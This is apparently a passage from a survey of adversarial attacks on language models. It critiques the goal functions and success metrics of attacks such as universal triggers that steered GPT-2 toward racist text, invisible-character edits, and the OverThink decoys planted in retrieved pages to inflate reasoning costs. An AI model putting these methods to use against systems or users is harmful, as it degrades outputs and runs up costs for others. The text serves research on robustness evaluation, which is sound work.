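| Retrieval and ranking | An ordered list of documents | A relevant document drops out of the top results | A chosen document enters the top results | Su and colleagues |
| Translation | A text | Little overlap with the reference | A chosen word appears | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
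| Summarisation | A text | The word at every position changes | Chosen keywords appear | Cheng and colleagues |
| Dialogue | A reply | An irrelevant or incoherent reply | A reply that complies with a request | Geisler and colleagues |
| Code | A program, or a label for one | The program fails its tests, or the label is wrong | The program contains a chosen flaw | None in the survey by Roth and colleagues |

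Code is in some ways easier to evaluate than ordinary text. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't change what the program does, so an attack can alter its input while preserving the meaning exactly. If the model writes code, running tests can show that the code is wrong. A targeted goal, such as making the model leave out a password check, is harder to check because the program might still pass every test of its ordinary functions.

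### Similarity scores

For models that return a single number, TextAttack counts an attack as successful if the output is at least 0.5 from the correct value, so a small change can succeed where a larger one fails. Suppose people rated the similarity of two sentences at 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the model gives 3.4. An attack that raises the output to 3.5 succeeds after moving it by only 0.1. An attack that lowers it to 2.6 moves it by 0.8 but fails, because 2.6 is only 0.4 from the correct value. The progress score is this same distance, so it is 0.4 both before and after the larger change. A search that starts at 3.4 is also unlikely to lower the output, because the score falls to zero as the output approaches 3.0.

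Measuring the change from the model's original output would fix this, but the difficulty of reaching the 0.5 threshold would still depend on the scale. If similarity runs from 0 to 1 and the correct value is 0.5, only an output of exactly 0 or 1 meets the goal. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's ordinary errors would often be enough. The rule also applies only when the correct value is stored as a decimal number, because TextAttack's code treats a whole number, such as 3, as the index of a label.

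An attacker with a practical motive is more likely to care about a cut-off. If a plagiarism checker flags any pair of essays with a similarity above 0.8, the attacker only needs to lower the score to 0.8 and gains nothing by lowering it further. The attack can then use the model's output, with its sign reversed, as the progress score.

### Tags and parse trees

A named entity recognizer labels every word, so the six-word sentence "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich" has six labels. The correct labels mark a two-word personal name, an organization and a place. The next table applies four possible tests of attack success to invented outputs for this sentence.

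| New output | Any tag changes | Every name is wrong | No person is found | A place is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Siemens" becomes a place | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Only "Lopez" is tagged as a person | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Neither "Maria" nor "Lopez" has a tag | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No names are found | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first test would give a much higher success rate than the second for the same attack. Boucher and colleagues used the last test for targeted attacks, requiring at least one word to receive the target label. They chose it because their changes often split words into pieces, which altered the number of tags. But "Munich" is already a place, so this sentence passes the test before the attack begins. A better test would require a new place or skip sentences that already contain one.

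TextAttack's goal for named entities is the opposite, to make a chosen type disappear by lowering the total confidence of all entities of that type. If the recognizer gives "Maria" 0.98 and "Lopez" 0.96, the total for people is 1.94, and hiding "Maria" alone lowers it to 0.96. When the recognizer lists each word separately, long names count for more. At a confidence of 0.9 per word, erasing one four-word name lowers the total by 3.6, while erasing two single-word names lowers it by only 1.8, even though that hides more people.

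An attack on a named-entity recognizer must also leave the correct tags unchanged. If an attacker replaces "Munich" with "spring", the recognizer is right to stop tagging the word as a place. *Breaking BERT* avoids this problem with two attacks. One replaces only the words around the names with synonyms, and the other replaces a name with another of the same type. The second can produce implausible sentences, such as "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Antarctica".

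Dependency parsing raises the same questions. The parser links each word, except the root, to the word it depends on. In "The chef served the fish with lemon", "with" depends on "fish". A parser that links it to "served" has made one error in seven words. That error might be enough for the attack to succeed, or the goal might require half the links to change.

When a single error is enough for an attack to succeed, long sentences look easier to attack. If each link has a 2% chance of changing, independently of the others, at least one changes in 18% of ten-word sentences and 55% of 40-word sentences. The share of links that changed is therefore useful to report alongside the success rate.

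A changed link may also be correct. If the attack replaces "lemon" with "pride", the chef now serves with pride, and "with" should be linked to "served". Scoring against the dataset's original parse would count this as an error. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020) trains its attack without labeled data, using a victim parser and two reference parsers. If the reference parsers give the same parse and the victim gives a different one, the victim is more likely to be wrong. All three could still make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on the same data, as they were in this experiment.

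### Answer spans

Many reading-comprehension models answer a question by marking a span in a passage. The model gives each word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. To force a span that runs from word $a$ to word $b$, an attacker can minimize the sum of two cross-entropies:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(a) - \log p_{\text{end}}(b)$$

Any wrong answer counted as success in Jia and Liang's attack. A targeted goal can specify a position or a text, and T3, the attack that adds a sentence in front of a review, has a version for each. The difference matters when the same words occur twice. If "January 2014" is in both the third and the ninth sentence, either occurrence satisfies a goal that specifies the text, but only one satisfies a goal that specifies the position. If a text goal requires an exact match, "in January 2014" counts as a failure, although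 anyone who asked the question would take it as the same answer.

### One search method with three goals

Wallace and colleagues call their phrases universal triggers. A trigger $t$ goes in front of an input $x$, and the attacker wants the model $f$ to give the target output $\tilde{y}$ for every input in a collection $D$:

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

The search starts with a neutral word or character, repeated to fill the trigger. It averages gradients over a batch of inputs, uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for each position, and keeps the best ones with a beam search. Only building a trigger requires white-box access, so one person could find a trigger and share it with others. The researchers ran this search on three kinds of model, changing only the loss $L$.

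#### A wrong class

For classifiers, the loss is the cross-entropy of the target label. Against a recurrent network that labels film reviews, a three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger. The attack excluded sentiment words, since a negative review that now begins with "amazing" may no longer be wholly negative.

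For entailment, adding one word before the second sentence was enough for the attack to succeed. The table shows the accuracy of ESIM, one of two models whose gradients guided the search, and of a third model that the search never used. Each row uses the word that lowered ESIM's accuracy most.

| Correct label | ESIM, before | ESIM, after | Unseen model, before | Unseen model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
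| Entailment | 89.5% | 0.03% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 84.6% | 0.5% | 83.0% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% | 73.3% | 85.2% | 60.7% |

The most effective word for attacking entailment examples was a negative one, which made the second of the two source models label 99.43% of them as contradictions. Some of those labels may have been correct, since adding a negation to a sentence can make it contradict another. But an unrelated noun from sport also brought accuracy on entailments below 1% on all three models, so the models were making real mistakes.

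The cause was largely in the training data. The people who wrote the sentences in SNLI used some words far more often in contradictions than elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues added each of the three words most strongly associated with contradiction to the entailment examples, without any search, and accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Contradictions were harder to flip, probably because models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't raise that overlap for every pair.

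#### A chosen answer

For reading comprehension, the trigger contains the attacker's target answer, and the search optimizes the words around it using the two-part loss for spans. Wallace and colleagues built one trigger for each of four question types in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. An attack succeeded only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. They then swapped in a different target answer without changing the surrounding words. The last column gives results for QANet, a model with a different architecture, with the original targets.

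| Question type | Questions | Success on BiDAF | Success with a new answer | Success on QANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 31.6% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Who | 1,109 | 48.3% | 40.8% | 21.9% |
| When | 713 | 44.0% | 45.3% | 20.8% |
| Where | 478 | 46.7% | 49.2% | 9.4% |

The new answer did better for three of the four question types, although it had not been used in the search. The surrounding words evidently make whatever stands between them look like an answer of the right type. When the questions were cut down to their first word, such as "when?", the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions, so the rest of the question had given BiDAF only a little protection.

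The abstract reports a 72% success rate for "why" questions, more than twice the 31.6% in the table. The higher figure is for a version of BiDAF with different word vectors. The researchers shortened the trigger by removing words and querying that model to see which removals helped. The result is valid for an attacker who can make such queries, but it is a poor summary of how well the original trigger worked.

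#### Text that resembles a target set

The third victim was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A trigger can't easily make such a model write one fixed text after every possible input, because it tends to continue whatever the user wrote. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for text with similar content to a set of racist statements. For a target text $y$, the attack minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\left(1 - p(y_i \mid t, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

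averaged over the target texts and user inputs. This is the score that Michel and colleagues used to make a reference translation less likely, turned round to make the targets more likely. Because it gives most weight to words that are already probable, it would be a bad choice for forcing an exact sentence, which also needs the words that are hardest to produce. It suits a looser goal, in which the model only has to write something of the same kind.

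The researchers first used tweets as the targets and user inputs. Using thirty handwritten statements of about ten words as targets, with no user input, worked about as well. The loss has no criterion for success, so they read 100 outputs and judged 63% to be explicitly racist and 98% to be offensive or about race. With only the name of a racial group as the prompt, 2% of 100 outputs were explicitly racist, so the trigger caused most of the racist outputs. The trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, where the rate was 58%.

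The three results can't be ranked by difficulty because one is an accuracy (0.03%), one is an exact-match rate (48%) and one is the share of outputs that readers judged racist (63%). The reading comprehension trigger also had an advantage, since it contained the answer it was meant to produce.

### Changes that readers cannot see

Boucher and colleagues exploit the difference between the characters a computer stores and the text it displays. They alter text in four ways: with invisible characters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, control characters that change the display order, and characters followed by a backspace. In one example, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the digits are stored in reverse, so the account number in the French translation is 4321.

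The visible text hasn't changed, so its correct label or translation hasn't either, and a new wrong output is the model's mistake. Synonym swaps and forced keywords, by contrast, can change the correct output. The backspace version is harder to use in practice because copying text from a screen usually omits the deleted characters. The attacker would have to send the encoded text directly to the model.

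The goals are the usual targeted and untargeted ones, and untargeted attacks use the model's original output as the reference. For translation, the progress score is the edit distance from the original output in an untargeted attack and the distance to the target in a targeted one. The published algorithm keeps the candidate with the larger score in both cases, so a targeted attack would select outputs farther from the target. It should instead minimize that distance, as described in the accompanying text, so the algorithm seems to be missing a minus sign.

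The search, differential evolution, uses only the model's outputs. It keeps 32 candidates and improves them for up to ten rounds, so it tries up to about 350 candidates per input. Boucher and colleagues allowed up to five changes, counting each replaced letter or inserted invisible character as one.

| Task | Victim model | Goal | Inputs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | IBM's classifier | Untargeted | 250 | Performance falls by up to 75% |
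| Entailment | RoBERTa | Each of 3 labels | 100 | 80.0% success |
| Named entity recognition | BERT | Each of 4 labels | 500 | 90.2% success |
| Emotion classification | DistilBERT | Each of 6 labels | 500 | 79.2% success |

The targeted success rates need adjusting before comparison with other attacks. For entailment, one of the three targets was always the correct label, so about 33% of the attacks met their goal with no changes. If those all remained successes, attacks targeting wrong labels succeeded about 70% of the time. The same adjustment gives about 75% for emotions, which had six labels. The 90.2% for named entities is the hardest to interpret, because the test counts a sentence as a success even if it already contained the target type.

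For entailment, Boucher and colleagues also compared attacks that used the model's probabilities with attacks that used only its labels. With five changes, the attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time with probabilities and 79.6% with only labels. Probabilities helped a little more when fewer changes were allowed. One broken character can disrupt a whole word, so perhaps random candidates often reached the target without much guidance.

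For translation, the researchers attacked an English-to-French model on 500 sentences. They used edit distance to guide the search but measured the damage with BLEU against the dataset's translations, to check that the damage didn't appear only in the score the attack optimized. They also attacked Google's and Microsoft's services, using only 20 sentences because of the cost. Texts made to attack one service also damaged the other's translations.

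Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the entity recognizer or the emotion classifier. These models probably discard such characters before processing the text, or were trained on text that contained them.

One defense turned each text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped all the translation attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters. It also lowered BLEU on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it. Stripping invisible characters takes less computation, but it does nothing about look-alikes.

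### A change of place in a list

A search engine returns documents in order, so a single document's score means little by itself. Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.62 to a query and ranks 40th, while the tenth document has a similarity of 0.71. An attacker who wants the document on the first page of ten results has to raise its similarity above 0.71. Raising it to 0.70 could move the document up 29 places, to 11th, but the attack would still fail.

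The success test should therefore specify the position the document must reach. "Rises by ten places" would count a move from 990th to 980th, which no user would notice. Position is also a poor measure of progress, since it doesn't change until the document passes another one. Similarity changes with every edit, and attacks such as the corpus poisoning by Su and colleagues use it to guide the search. A small rise in similarity can still move the document up many places where scores are close together, though, and none where they are far apart.

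An attacker can make a search fail by altering either the query or the document, and Boucher and colleagues describe a case of each. In the first, Google returned about 990 million results for an ordinary phrase, but none for the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added. In the second, a dishonest firm could put invisible characters into the bad news in its financial filings so that analysts searching for the usual terms wouldn't find it. The search engine would still hold the document, but would index it under different character strings.

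*Boosting Big Brother*, a follow-up by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, turned this into a targeted attack that controls the results for particular queries. It worked on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. Whoever spreads an altered version of a phrase can decide what people see when they search for that version, because few other pages contain the same hidden characters.

Some systems combine ranking with classification, and an attack on one part can damage the other. A fact-verification system, for example, retrieves evidence for a claim and then decides whether the evidence supports it. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the invisible changes to the evidence to minimize the logit of the correct verdict. The attack often hid the names and main verbs that connected the evidence to the claim. This misled the classifier, as intended, but also affected whether the system retrieved the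 evidence. A success test based only on the classifier's verdict would miss the effect on retrieval.

### Results on newer models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on an older model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and added filters to make the triggers read more naturally. The best triggers cut accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones.

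Those numbers look stronger than the 29.1% and 23.6% from 2019, but the new triggers include words of praise and abuse, which the earlier study barred. Putting three insults in front of a favorable review makes its correct label doubtful. Repeating one negative word three times lowered accuracy to 38%, and a random search with the same filters lowered it to 9%, so the gradient search added little. Training the classifier on the triggers raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. The experiment is weak evidence about how robust current language models are.

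A large language model used as a classifier, as in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), can also fail without giving a wrong label. Asked whether a review is positive or negative, it might answer "mixed" or refuse. Both responses would be successes under an untargeted goal that accepts anything except the correct label, but neither would be under a targeted goal. The library by Morris and colleagues now has a function that alters a prompt and collects a language model's answers, with this sentiment question as its example. The function returns pairs of prompts and answers but doesn't test for success, so the user has to decide how to treat an answer that matches no label.

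Language models that grade text return scores, as similarity models do. The choice of grader matters, since the attack on Llama 3 by Huang and colleagues had a much higher success rate with specialized safety judges than with general-purpose models. Most of the other recent evidence concerns dialogue and translation, including the attacks on GPT-4.1 by Bullwinkel and colleagues and on commercial translators in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*.

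The results for tagging, parsing and invisible characters come from models built in 2021 or earlier, and some of the mechanisms may have weakened since. Many newer models can break any text down into bytes, so they have no unknown characters to replace with a placeholder. But a look-alike letter still gives them a different sequence of tokens than the ordinary letter does, and reversed digits still reach them in reverse. Tagging has also changed, because a language model may list the names in a sentence instead of tagging each word. The success test then has to compare two lists of names, and it needs a rule for whether "Lopez" and "Maria Lopez" count as the same answer.

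## Goals other than a wrong answer: unchanged predictions, longer outputs and lower confidence

A model can fail without giving a wrong answer. It may remain confident in its answer to a question that no longer makes sense, or take twenty times as long to produce a translation. To cause such failures, an attacker needs a goal function that measures something other than whether the output is wrong.

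### Deleting words while the prediction holds

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which deletes as much of a text as it can without changing the model's prediction. It ranks words by importance, as TextFooler does, but starts from the other end of the ranking:

1. Record the model's prediction for the full text.
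2. Estimate how far the model's confidence in that prediction would fall without each remaining word.
3. Delete the word that matters least and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

The method has to rank the words again after each deletion because removing one word can change the importance of the others. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one deletion. The researchers estimated importance from gradients, and this picked the same words as testing the deletion of each word in turn. They also used beam search to find shorter results.

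They tried this on reading comprehension (SQuAD), entailment (SNLI) and questions about images. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the passage, first sentence or image intact. In one SQuAD passage, the Panthers practiced at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model's answer was "Stanford University" at every step below.

| Question | Confidence in the answer's start | Confidence in its end |
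|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first deletion removes the team's name from the question, which leaves two possible answers in the passage. The model's confidence barely changes until "Where" is deleted as well.

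On average, 2.3 words remained of each SQuAD question, 1.5 of each SNLI sentence and 2.3 of each question about an image. The model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on the image questions. Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the scores for the other two tasks are percentages of correct answers.

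| Task | People, full text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 |

People did much worse on most of the reduced texts, but their score for "neither" hardly changed, perhaps because that is the sensible choice when a sentence has shrunk to one word. They got 61% of the reduced contradictions right, well above the 33% expected from guessing, so some of those fragments still carried information. When people compared the reduced texts with versions that had lost the same number of words at random, they showed little preference for either.

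A classifier has to give some label even to nonsense, so keeping the same label is not a mistake in itself. The problem is the high confidence, which the researchers attribute to training that rewards confidence on real texts and never includes a text that deserves no label. A probability of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the text contains enough evidence for the answer.

Another possible explanation is that a single word can be good evidence in a flawed dataset. The trigger experiments by Wallace and colleagues showed that some words in SNLI occur far more often with one label than with the others. When Feng and colleagues gave their reduced SNLI sentences to a different model, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, as it might if both models had learned the same pattern from the data.

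The researchers' explanation gained some support when they retrained the models to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced text. Accuracy on normal texts stayed about the same, but input reduction now left 5.0 words of a SQuAD question instead of 2.3, and people's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened texts had no such effect. All these models date from 2018 or earlier, so the numbers don't apply to current ones.

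TextAttack includes input reduction as a goal function. By default, the goal is to reduce the text to one word without changing the predicted label. This is a strict target, since the average reduced text in all three experiments was longer than one word.

### Changing the correct answer but not the output

An attacker can also change what a text means and hope that the model doesn't react. If someone edits "the pharmacy is open on Sunday" to "the pharmacy is closed on Sunday" and the translation still says "open", the output is now wrong even though it hasn't changed. Writing $f$ for the model's output and $y$ for the correct one, the attack needs

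$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad y(x') \neq y(x)$$

The goal function can check only the first condition, which the unaltered text already meets. The constraints usually preserve meaning, but here they must ensure that it has changed, because a synonym swap would pass the output test without exposing any fault.

The sentence-hiding attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues guarantees a change in meaning by adding a whole sentence, which a correct translation would have to include.

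A model that learns to ignore synonym swaps might also learn to ignore small edits that matter, such as an added "not". A tester who runs only ordinary attacks would see that the model resists synonym swaps better but would not detect this problem.

### Delaying the end of a translation

A translation model writes one token at a time until it produces an end token or reaches a maximum length. Each token requires another run of the decoder, so the length of the output largely determines the time and energy used. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,455 public translation models and found that almost all the available maximum-length settings were between 500 and 600 tokens. Normal translations are much shorter. In one German sentence, adding one letter raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

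Their white-box attack looks for input words that affect the following score, which it tries to lower:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{end}} + p_i^{o_i}\right)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{end}}$ is the probability of the end token at position $i$, and $p_i^{o_i}$ is the probability of the token the translation model currently outputs there. Lowering $p_i^{\text{end}}$ makes the model less likely to stop, while lowering $p_i^{o_i}$ pushes it toward different words, which may delay the end token.

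The average probability of the end token is only a rough guide to when the output will stop. Suppose the end token has probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60 over four positions for one altered input, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 for another. The first has the lower average (0.16 against 0.18), but its output ends at the fourth position. The second can continue past that position if another token there has a probability of, say, 0.45.

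NMTSloth works around this by using the score only to choose which words to change and to suggest replacement tokens. It then runs the translator on the candidates and keeps the one with the longest output. The table shows how much a single edit increased the number of decoder runs, averaged over 1,000 sentences per translator. The fourth column gives results for edits where a language model picks a replacement that keeps the sentence's grammatical structure.

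| Translator | Added character | Replaced token | Same structure | Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 564% | 2,698% | 142% | 4% |
| AllenAI | 35% | 25% | 66% | 2% |
| Google T5 | 169% | 307% | 78% | 7% |

An increase of 2,698% means about 28 times as many runs. Seq2Sick, which tries to change every output word, had almost no effect on length, so an attack that damages a translation doesn't necessarily slow it down. The translators also had different limits on output length, 512 tokens for Helsinki-NLP and 200 for the other two.

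The abstract reports that one edit raised processor time by 85% to 3,153%, but this range covers only the most effective type of edit for each translator. Adding a character to AllenAI's input raised processor time by only 27%. Chen and colleagues measured computation but not translation quality, so their results don't show whether the longer output still contained a correct translation.

Lowering the maximum length would limit the damage but also cut off legitimate translations. In a collection of United Nations documents, half of the Russian translations from Chinese were at least 42 tokens long. The researchers instead trained a small classifier to recognize the attack from the encoder's output, before the translator produces any text. It was at least 87% accurate and added less than 1% to the resources needed for a normal translation. But they tested it on the same kinds of edits it was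 trained on, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to fool it as well.

*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the study, covers nine models, including one that writes code, and adds an attack that doesn't need gradients. According to its abstract, one edit increases response time by an average of 325% to 3,244%. Its list of contributions gives a range of 291% to 12,536% and does not limit the figure to one edit. The effect is clearly large, but its size depends on the model and the number of edits.

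### Making a language model reason for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps and often hide them from the user. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) makes a model write more of these steps by putting a decoy problem into a web page, document or code file that an application will retrieve. The model works through the decoy and then answers the user's unchanged question as usual, so the user may notice only a delay.

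If $R(q, z)$ is the number of reasoning tokens for question $q$ and retrieved text $z$, the attacker looks for an altered text $z'$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(q, z') \mid \text{the answer stays about the same}\right]$$

This average covers only the runs in which the answer stays the same. A decoy that adds 30,000 tokens but preserves the answer one time in ten would therefore score higher than one that adds 20,000 and nearly always preserves it. Kumar and colleagues also restrict the search to texts that preserve the answer, which the attack needs to go unnoticed by users.

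This attack has no target text whose probability a gradient could raise, so it starts from a problem already known to take many tokens and uses a language model to develop versions that take even more. Problems that people find hard are not always the best starting point. Across three models (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1), a Sudoku puzzle took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923.

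Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold on the factual questions in FreshQA, 46-fold on SQuAD and 12-fold on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning. Coding agents used up to 17 times as many. Kumar and colleagues report that the answers remained correct. The multiples are hard to compare because they depend on how much reasoning a question needed without the decoy. A decoy that adds 9,000 tokens would multiply a 200-token chain of reasoning by 46 but a 750-token chain by only 13.

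Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro. At that price, a decoy that takes 20,000 tokens adds $5.40 to the cost of a single question. If users pay a flat subscription, the company running the application bears that cost.

Some other recent attacks on reasoning can change the answer. Kumar and colleagues describe one that uses gradients to find a suffix that causes up to nine times as many reasoning steps. Another, CatAttack, adds an irrelevant remark to a problem and more than triples the odds of a wrong answer. Of the six attacks they compare, they credit only OverThink and OTora, an attack on agents, with preserving accuracy. This is the developers' own comparison, and it has at least one inconsistency. They describe ReasoningBomb in the text as working without access to the model's internals, but list it in the table as needing that access.

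### Lowering confidence or hiding one type of name

TextAttack's LogitSum goal is to lower the sum of a classifier's logits. According to the documentation, this can reduce the model's overall confidence, but for a model that uses softmax, the sum is a poor measure of confidence. Logits of 5 and 1 add up to 6 and give the first label a probability of 98.2%. Subtracting 3 from both lowers the sum to 0 but leaves the probability unchanged. Logits of 4 and −6 have an even lower sum, −2, but raise the probability above 99.99%. If the outputs are already probabilities, their sum is always 1, so the score can't change.

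Summing the scores makes more sense for a model that scores several categories independently, such as a moderation system with separate outputs for insults and threats. A lower total then means the system detects less abuse overall.

The default success test requires the first logit to be below 0.5, but the first label is not necessarily the predicted one. If the labels are "negative" and "positive", a clearly positive review may meet the test before the attack starts. The search could also lower the sum of the logits by reducing the second one, which doesn't help the attack pass the test.

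TextAttack's goal for hiding one type of name also lowers a total, but this total has an obvious minimum of zero, which it reaches when the recognizer no longer reports any names of that type.

#### Miscalibration without a changed label

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80%. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tried to break this match without changing any predicted label. If $k$ is the predicted label, their underconfidence and overconfidence attacks minimize

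$$p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - p_k$$

and reject any change that would flip the label. The first is the lead that an ordinary untargeted attack tries to eliminate, except that this attack stops just short of a tie. A third attack uses the correct labels to make the classifier unsure when it is right and certain when it is wrong.

The experiments were on images. These are the results for a ResNet. Its accuracy was 88.1%, and none of the attacks changed that. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with images grouped by confidence.

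| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.12 |
| Unsure when right, certain when wrong | 50.2% | 0.61 |

Overconfidence did less damage because the classifier was usually right, so even complete certainty would exceed its accuracy by only about 12 points. It also took more queries to produce. Raising confidence by ten points from about 90% took 36.5 queries on average, compared with 8.5 for lowering it by the same amount.

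Such an attack would not change accuracy, but it could still disrupt systems that act on confidence. If a company sends every decision below 70% confidence to a human reviewer, an underconfidence attack could send reviewers many easy cases, while an overconfidence attack could keep real mistakes from reaching them. Obadinma and colleagues could bring the probabilities of the top two labels very close together because they could change pixels by tiny amounts. Swapping words changes the probabilities in larger jumps, so stopping just before the label flips would probably be harder in a text attack.

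#### Confidence stated in words

Language models can also state their confidence, as in "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, try to lower this number while keeping the altered question similar to the original. The answer may change or stay the same. One of their attacks adapts TextFooler to rank words by how much the stated confidence falls when each is removed. A simpler attack makes random synonym swaps, exchanges neighboring words or removes words.

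They tested both on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, using three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence. The averages over all 24 combinations were:

| Attack | Questions with lower confidence | Average fall on those questions | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted TextFooler | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% |
| Random word edits | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% |

Averaged over all questions, stated confidence fell by 5.8 and 7.6 points, far less than the reduction of up to 30% reported in the paper's introduction. The ranking did no better than random edits, although the comparison isn't fair because only the random attack could remove words or change their order. Stated confidence may also be a poor guide for a search because models tend to give round numbers, so deleting different words will often produce the same confidence.

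If an edit makes a question harder to understand, the model should be less sure of its answer, so this attack can count a sensible loss of confidence as a success. The similarity constraint is supposed to prevent that, but a question can lose an important word and still be very similar to the original. Input reduction, by contrast, exposes models that stay confident after a question has lost its meaning.

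### Deciding when to stop

An attack on a label is complete once the label changes, but an attack on length or confidence has no such clear endpoint. If an attack has doubled the length of a translation, tripling it would be better, and the only fixed limit is the translator's maximum output length.

TextAttack lets users mark a goal as "maximizable", so that the search pushes the score as high as it can instead of looking for a success. Since the query budget is unlimited by default, such a search may continue until it has no more changes to try. An attack that triples the output length after 100 queries might multiply it by ten after 10,000, so a reported increase means little without the number of queries.

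The alternative is to choose a threshold. Obadinma and colleagues stop their calibration attacks when the quantity they minimize falls below 0.01 or the attack reaches its maximum number of steps. Chen and colleagues count an NMTSloth attack as successful when the number of extra decoder runs is at least $\lambda$ times the mean squared error of the run counts for normal inputs of the same length. By this measure, attacks designed to cause mistranslations could succeed on half or more of the inputs for Helsinki-NLP with $\lambda = 0$, but all of them fell below 5% with $\lambda = 5$.

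The researchers justify $\lambda = 3$ by saying that 99.73% of inputs lie within three times the mean squared error. That rule applies to the standard deviation of a normal distribution, not to a mean squared error. If output lengths have a standard deviation of four tokens, three standard deviations are 12 tokens, but three times the squared error is 48. Their test is therefore stricter than they suggest whenever the standard deviation is more than one token.

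A threshold can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against Helsinki-NLP, replacing tokens lengthened outputs far more on average than adding characters did. But with the threshold set at $\lambda = 5$, adding characters succeeded on 98% of inputs and replacing tokens on 76%. Token replacement probably produced very long outputs for some sentences and little change for others. It would therefore suit an attacker who wants to run up a large bill, while adding characters would suit one who needs to delay a particular message.

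## When the goal is met but the attack has not succeeded

A goal function evaluates only the victim model's output, so it counts an attack as a success even when the new output is correct for the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. This meets the goal, but most readers would also label the altered text negative.

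An altered text is valid if the reference output is still correct for it. Attacks rely on their constraints to keep texts valid, so when the constraints are loose, a high success rate can include many invalid texts like the motorbike review.

### How people rate the altered texts

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and by Alzantot's genetic attack preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did not ask how similar the texts were, because people may call two sentences similar that differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They set 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid text, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

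A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. People shown a mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler could tell them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

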